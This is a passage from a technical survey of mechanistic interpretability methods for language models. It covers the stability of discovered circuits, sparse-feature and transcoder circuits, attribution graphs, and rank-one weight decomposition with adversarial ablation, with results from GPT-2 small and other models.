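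This is good evidence that different edge sets can implement the same mechanism, but it doesn't show that they always do. The published IOI circuit detects the repeated name through both duplicate-token heads and induction heads. A circuit with either route alone might do well on every ordinary IOI prompt. Two such circuits, one for each route, would then transfer to each other's prompts even though they work differently. To tell them apart, a tester would have to intervene on the components themselves or use prompts on which the two routes lead to different outputs.

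### One circuit from several mechanisms

The opposite error is also possible, because a single stable circuit can combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In the entity binding task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. They ran EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of edges.

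| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit worked on the other task, but the mixed circuit did well on both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A tester who saw only the mixed circuit's faithfulness scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

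The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of each task, such as IOI sentences with three people instead of two or with letters instead of names, and searched for a circuit on each. They then tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts; in 86, only one did; and in 7, neither did. None of the seven IOI pairs in GPT-2 small transferred in both directions.

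Edge overlap predicted these results poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer, so a tester would have had to run the circuits to tell the first two groups apart.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts before searching. They score every edge on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and look for one circuit per cluster. This separated different tasks cleanly. Within a task, it also separated the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, but the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants in only four of them. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. Clustering can therefore find possible differences, but the tester has to check them by running each circuit on the other clusters.

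### Alternatives when the model is unsure

How many alternative circuits a search finds also depends on how confident the model is. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of 12 MLP neurons, which are small enough to test all 4,096 subsets. The experiment tests neurons, not edges, but it finds every alternative within a group, which a search over all of a model's edges can't do.

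The prompts were two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from a run on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (here, Simba) on 28 of 32 questions, while copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

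The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the answer had one to eight neurons, and on 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data and calls the finding exploratory.

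This pattern would follow if the neurons' effects on the logit difference add up. Two non-overlapping subsets could then each change the answer only if the whole group's effect were at least about twice the logit difference, which is more likely when that difference is small. The number of alternative circuits would therefore depend on the prompt's difficulty as well as the model's structure, so a tester should compare circuits on prompts with similar logit differences.

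Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why stability isn't enough. In Qwen3 0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities. The result was stable, in that the same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The experiment therefore gave no sign that the neurons carried information about which city was right.

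### A procedure for checking stability

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. **Repeat the search at least five times.** Change one thing at a time: the seed for learned masks, the order of heads for ACDC, and the names and sampled sentences for every method. In their experiments, Bayat Makou and colleagues needed two to five runs per condition to detect differences between conditions reliably. With five independent runs, an edge that the method selects 90% of the time has a 99% chance of appearing in at least three, while an edge that it selects 10% of the time has a chance below 1%.
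2. **Report edge overlap for pairs of runs.** Give the average and the lowest value, next to the overlap expected by chance. Two random circuits with $n_1$ and $n_2$ edges in a graph of $N$ edges share about $n_1 n_2 / N$. Also report how many edges appear in one run, in two, and so on up to all of them. Node overlap needs its own chance level.
3. **Test the majority circuit.** Keep the edges that appear in more than half of the runs and score them at the edge level. If this circuit works as well as the individual ones, the remaining edges are probably interchangeable or noise.
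4. **Test each circuit on the others' prompts.** Do this separately for each template, name order and level of difficulty. If transfer fails in both directions, search on each group of prompts separately.
5. **Search for an alternative with an overlap penalty.** If one turns up, compare both circuits with the full model using corrupted values and the full output distribution. Then change single components in the model and in each circuit, as in the A-or-B example, and see which circuit responds as the model does.
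6. **Run the search on models with scrambled weights.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such controls for all interpretability methods. If $b$ of $B$ scrambled models score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$, so 20 scrambled models are enough to reach 0.048.

If several circuits still fit equally well, the tester should publish all of them, along with the edges they share and the tests that failed to distinguish them.

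## Circuits that cut across attention heads

Most of the tests so far treat attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes of the graph. If a model spreads one operation over several heads, this choice of nodes alone can make a simple circuit look distributed.

Suppose three heads in layer 1 together mark each token with the identity of the token before it, and each writes a third of the mark. Three heads in layer 3 read the whole mark, and each adds 1.2 to the logit difference, for a total of 3.6. If these effects are linear, the head-level graph has nine edges between the two groups, and corrupting any one of them lowers the logit difference by only 0.4. ACDC with a threshold of 0.5 would remove all nine. A graph with one node for writing the mark and one for reading it has a single edge, with an effect of 3.6.

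Grouping attention heads tells us something about the model only if their contributions rise and fall together across many prompts. On a single prompt, one can group any components that raise the score of the right answer. In factual recall, for example, subject heads and relation heads both raise the score of "basketball", but they respond to different words, so merging them would hide a real difference.

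### Sparse features as nodes

One alternative is to use *features*, which are directions in the model's activations that each stand for some property of the text, such as being inside brackets. A *sparse autoencoder* learns them by rewriting an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f.$$

Each entry of $f$ gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_D$ is its direction. Training keeps $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while penalising the total strength, so most entries are zero. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of 24,576 features for GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. They replaced each MLP layer with a *transcoder*, which has the same form as a dictionary but predicts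 the layer's output from its input.

Scoring an edge is then simple. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later transcoder reads along the direction $e_j$ (its row of $W_E$), then $i$ contributes

$$f_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

to the input of $j$. When the signal passes through an attention head, the contribution becomes $f_i A\, e_j^\top W_O W_V d_i$, where $A$ is the attention weight between the two positions. These scores need no gradient approximation as long as the attention weights stay fixed. To explain the weights themselves, Ge and colleagues split each attention score into terms from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position.

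They find a circuit by working backwards from the output and dropping any feature whose contribution falls below a threshold as soon as they reach it, so it passes no credit to earlier features. On 20 IOI sentences, this recovered more of the logit than scoring every feature first and pruning afterwards. They calculate the share of the logit recovered by adding up contributions, without ablation, so backup heads can't distort it. But this calculation takes the model's attention as given, so it doesn't show that the circuit could produce that attention by itself.

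For IOI, Ge and colleagues compared two prompts that differ only in whether Mary or John comes first. They describe the results as strongly consistent with the published circuit. Seven of the ten heads they list are among the 26 heads in that circuit, and none of the ten is a duplicate-token head or a negative name mover.

The model used the same heads on both prompts but different features. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", "Mary" activates a feature for names that follow "and". The second "John" activates an induction feature that predicts "and", and at the final "to" the model uses this signal to find the name after "and". When "Mary" comes first, this route would give the wrong name, and the model relies instead on a feature for the likely main topic of the text. This may be part of what the original IOI study measured as the position signal. Ge and colleagues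 call their interpretation non-rigorous, and it rests on one pair of prompts, but comparing only the heads would have missed the difference.

Sparse autoencoders can also be used to find a circuit of attention heads rather than features. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained a small autoencoder on ten examples and labelled each head's output with its strongest feature. They included a head in the circuit if its labels appeared only on IOI prompts and not on matched prompts without a right answer. This took seconds and matched the published heads better than ACDC did. The edge-level version counts which labels occur together in pairs of heads, then converts the counts into a score for each head, so its output is still a list of heads. Two unconnected heads can also have matching labels because both respond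 to a third.

### What attribution graphs leave out

*Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers. For each prompt, the method produces an *attribution graph*, which shows how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output. The method freezes the attention patterns for the prompt, so the connections between features are linear (summary in *Paper of the Day*).

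An attribution graph of this kind can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. This omission is serious for IOI and induction. On an IOI prompt, the graph could show a name mover copying "Mary" to the end of the sentence but would lack the edges from the S-inhibition heads into the name mover's query. It would also lack the edge from a previous-token head to an induction head's key.

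*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds these interactions to the graphs. This addresses the missing queries and keys but doesn't identify operations that several heads share, according to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026).

### Splitting the weights into rank-one parts

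Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices plus a small remainder, $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$. Each part $u_c v_c^\top$ has rank one, which means that it reads a single direction, $v_c$, and writes a single direction, $u_c$.
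2. Train a second network to give each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token.
3. Multiply each part by a number $m_c$ anywhere between $g_c$ and 1, and run the model with the changed weights. A part with importance 1 stays intact, while a part with importance 0 can be removed fully, partly or not at all.
4. Penalise any change in the model's output, using the KL divergence. Choose some of the $m_c$ at random and others by gradient ascent, to do as much damage as possible.
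5. Penalise importance too, so that each input needs as few parts as possible.

The damaging choices in step 4 are the adversarial ablations. An ordinary circuit test can miss a helpful part and an opposing part whose effects cancel, because it removes both at once. An adversarial ablation can remove only the helpful one, so both have to count as important. The requirement also rules out a decomposition that has a separate part for every training prompt, because parts meant for other prompts would interfere whenever they were left on.

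It doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, though. In the saturating model, once the method marks one head as important, an adversary can change the other in any way without affecting the output, so the penalty on importance still favours keeping only one.

A rank-one part can span all the heads in a layer, because the layer stores their weights together in one matrix, but it can't span layers. One part could in principle cover what name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have in common, but not the third name mover, 10.0, which is in layer 10. The lookup of athletes' sports, which runs through several MLP layers, would also be split into several parts. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping parts from different matrices, but they rarely used it.

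### Previous-token attention in a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. They found about 10,000 parts in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token.

In layer 1, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so a head-level analysis would call it the previous-token head. But other heads in the layer also attend there. The decomposition attributes much of this to one query part and one key part, both active on more than 96% of tokens. For head $h$, the pair adds

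$$(v_q \cdot x_t)\,\big(u_q^{h\top} R_\tau\, u_k^h\big)\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

to the score between positions $t$ and $s$, where $R_\tau$ accounts for the distance between them. This term was largest at short distances in several heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there strongly, whereas removing any other query part made no visible difference.

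The ablation is much better evidence of a cross-head circuit than the spread of the weights, because a part spans every head unless training concentrates it in a few. Training did concentrate some parts, such as a query part for verbs like "is" and "seems" that has most of its weight in two heads. The same heads also have several functions, since the previous-token query part combines with a different key part to direct attention to punctuation.

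Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads read through their values and found about as much overlap as between random matrices, or slightly less. The heads therefore seem to share the computation that determines when to attend to earlier tokens, but to move different information. In a graph with split inputs, it would make sense to merge their query and key edges and keep their value edges separate.

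The researchers also traced individual predictions. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They searched for the parts of the model behind this prediction, once with adversarial ablation and once without.

| Search | Parts in circuit | Probability of "her", rest removed | Probability of "her", adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
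| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit scores very well on the usual test, even better than the full model. It carries the femaleness of "princess" forward and detects that a pronoun should follow "lost", but it omits the parts that suppress competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many circuits found with learned masks have the same flaw. That is plausible, given how often circuits in earlier sections outscored their models by leaving out opposing components. But a circuit that fails an adversarial test isn't necessarily wrong, because an adversary can also exploit combinations of tiny effects that never matter in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much robustness to require.

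### Induction, two facts and an IOI prompt

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) tested an earlier version of the method, which used random ablations but no adversary, on a two-layer induction model with one head per layer. The method recovered the expected circuit, with a single part for each query and key matrix and for the first layer's value matrix. The second layer's value matrix needed 11 parts, about five of them active at a time, probably because it has to identify which of 128 tokens to copy. The decomposed model's output was almost identical to the original's, but its attention in the first layer differed noticeably (a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second). Because each layer had only one head, the experiment couldn't test whether the method recognises an operation that several heads share.

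Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Among 96 active parts, they found two in the first MLP layer that were specific to Bryant's name and one specific to "Woods". Removing the directions specific to one athlete from the original weights made the model much less likely to predict his sport and had little effect on its prediction for the other. They suggest that some facts originate in the first MLP layer, but the edit might instead have damaged the model's recognition of the name. They report that the edited model still completes "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". This doesn't rule out either explanation, because the edited direction responds to "Woods", which isn't in that prompt.

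Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) give the most detailed analysis of IOI at this level in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They split each of the 72 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 small into 6,144 rank-one parts. Their method ties each part to a feature in the residual stream and makes it active only when that feature is. It also trains the parts to reproduce the output of their own matrix, which is easier in a deep model than working back from the final output.

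The analysis of the prompt about Mary and John started from the published heads. In duplicate-token head 3.0, the attention from the second "John" to the first came mainly from a query part and a key part that both respond to "John". Removing these parts suppressed that attention. An output part of the same head that responds to repeated names ranked at or near the top in separate tests on artificial lists of repeated tokens and names.

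Previous-token head 4.11 is less uniform than its label suggests. When it attends from "went" to "John", the strongest contributions come from parts that are active on nearly every token. But parts for "name" and "follows a name" also contribute, and removing them changed the attention the most. The head's output then marks "went" as following a name, and another part indicates a name such as John or James.

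Cao and colleagues traced this signal into induction head 5.5, where a query part for names interacts with a key part for tokens that follow a name. Removing the pair eliminated the induction pattern. But "and" also follows a name in this sentence, so the labels don't explain why the head attends to "went". They acknowledge that they found no part for "the token after John". The main value part in name mover 9.6 responds to "Mary" as a female name, so it couldn't distinguish Mary from Anna. The edges are probably real, but these parts are too coarse to carry all the information the task needs.

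The analysis also can't show whether the heads are the right units, because it examines only one published head at a time. In their behavioural tests, Cao and colleagues required only a quarter of an output part's squared reading weights to lie in a head before attributing the part to that head, so most of the part could belong to other heads.

### How far the tests have gone

| Study | IOI | Factual recall | Simpler behaviour |
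|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Two prompts in detail, 20 for the pruning test | – | Brackets, induction |
| O'Neill and Bui | 250 sentences, heads only | – | Greater-Than, docstring |
| Christensen and Smith | – | Two sentences, plus a check of the edits on 100 synthetic facts | Toy induction |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | – | – | Previous-token attention, pronouns, brackets |
| Cao and colleagues | One prompt | – | – |

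The pruning test by Ge and colleagues comes closest to a faithfulness curve for IOI, but it holds attention fixed. Cao and colleagues' edits show that particular parts control the attention of particular heads, but not that these parts together make the model predict the right name. These results therefore don't yet show whether either approach describes IOI with fewer edges than a head-level method at the same faithfulness.

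It is also unclear whether VPD scales to larger models. Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models by asking a language model to pick the odd one out of five text examples, four of which activated the same part. Guessing would score 20%. VPD scored 37% in GPT-2 small but only 20% in Gemma 2 2B and 22% in Qwen3 8B, while their own method scored 57% to 68%. VPD stayed close to chance in the larger models even when they counted only clearly important parts, though the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method. Their method's parts are easier to interpret, but it omits adversarial ablation and so lacks the protection against omitted or cancelling parts that VPD was designed to provide.

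### New sources of error

Features only approximate the outputs of heads and MLP layers, and the difference is called *reconstruction error*. Ge and colleagues removed the error terms before tracing a circuit because nobody can interpret them, although they note that the terms help the model perform. If part of the signal about the repeated name lies in the error, the graph will lack an edge that the model uses. A tester should keep an error node for each layer and report how much of the logit difference passes through it.

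Parameter decomposition has reconstruction error too. With all parts active, VPD's version of the four-layer model had a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important parts active, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model reached after about a tenth of its training. Adversarial search over the supposedly unimportant parts produced a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160 steps.

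A transcoder can also match an MLP layer's output by a different computation, in which case ablating its features tests the transcoder rather than the original layer. Rank-one parts have an advantage here because a tester can subtract them from the original model's weights and then run that model. The edges between parts are less reliable because Bushnaq and colleagues score them with gradients, which underestimate effects when attention is saturated, as they also do for edges between heads.

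Finally, a dictionary can split one feature into several narrower ones, which turns a single strong edge back into many weak ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged their transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion. By contrast, the number of VPD parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available grew eightfold. Before describing a feature circuit as distributed, a tester should repeat the search with a smaller and a larger dictionary and check whether the edge count changes.
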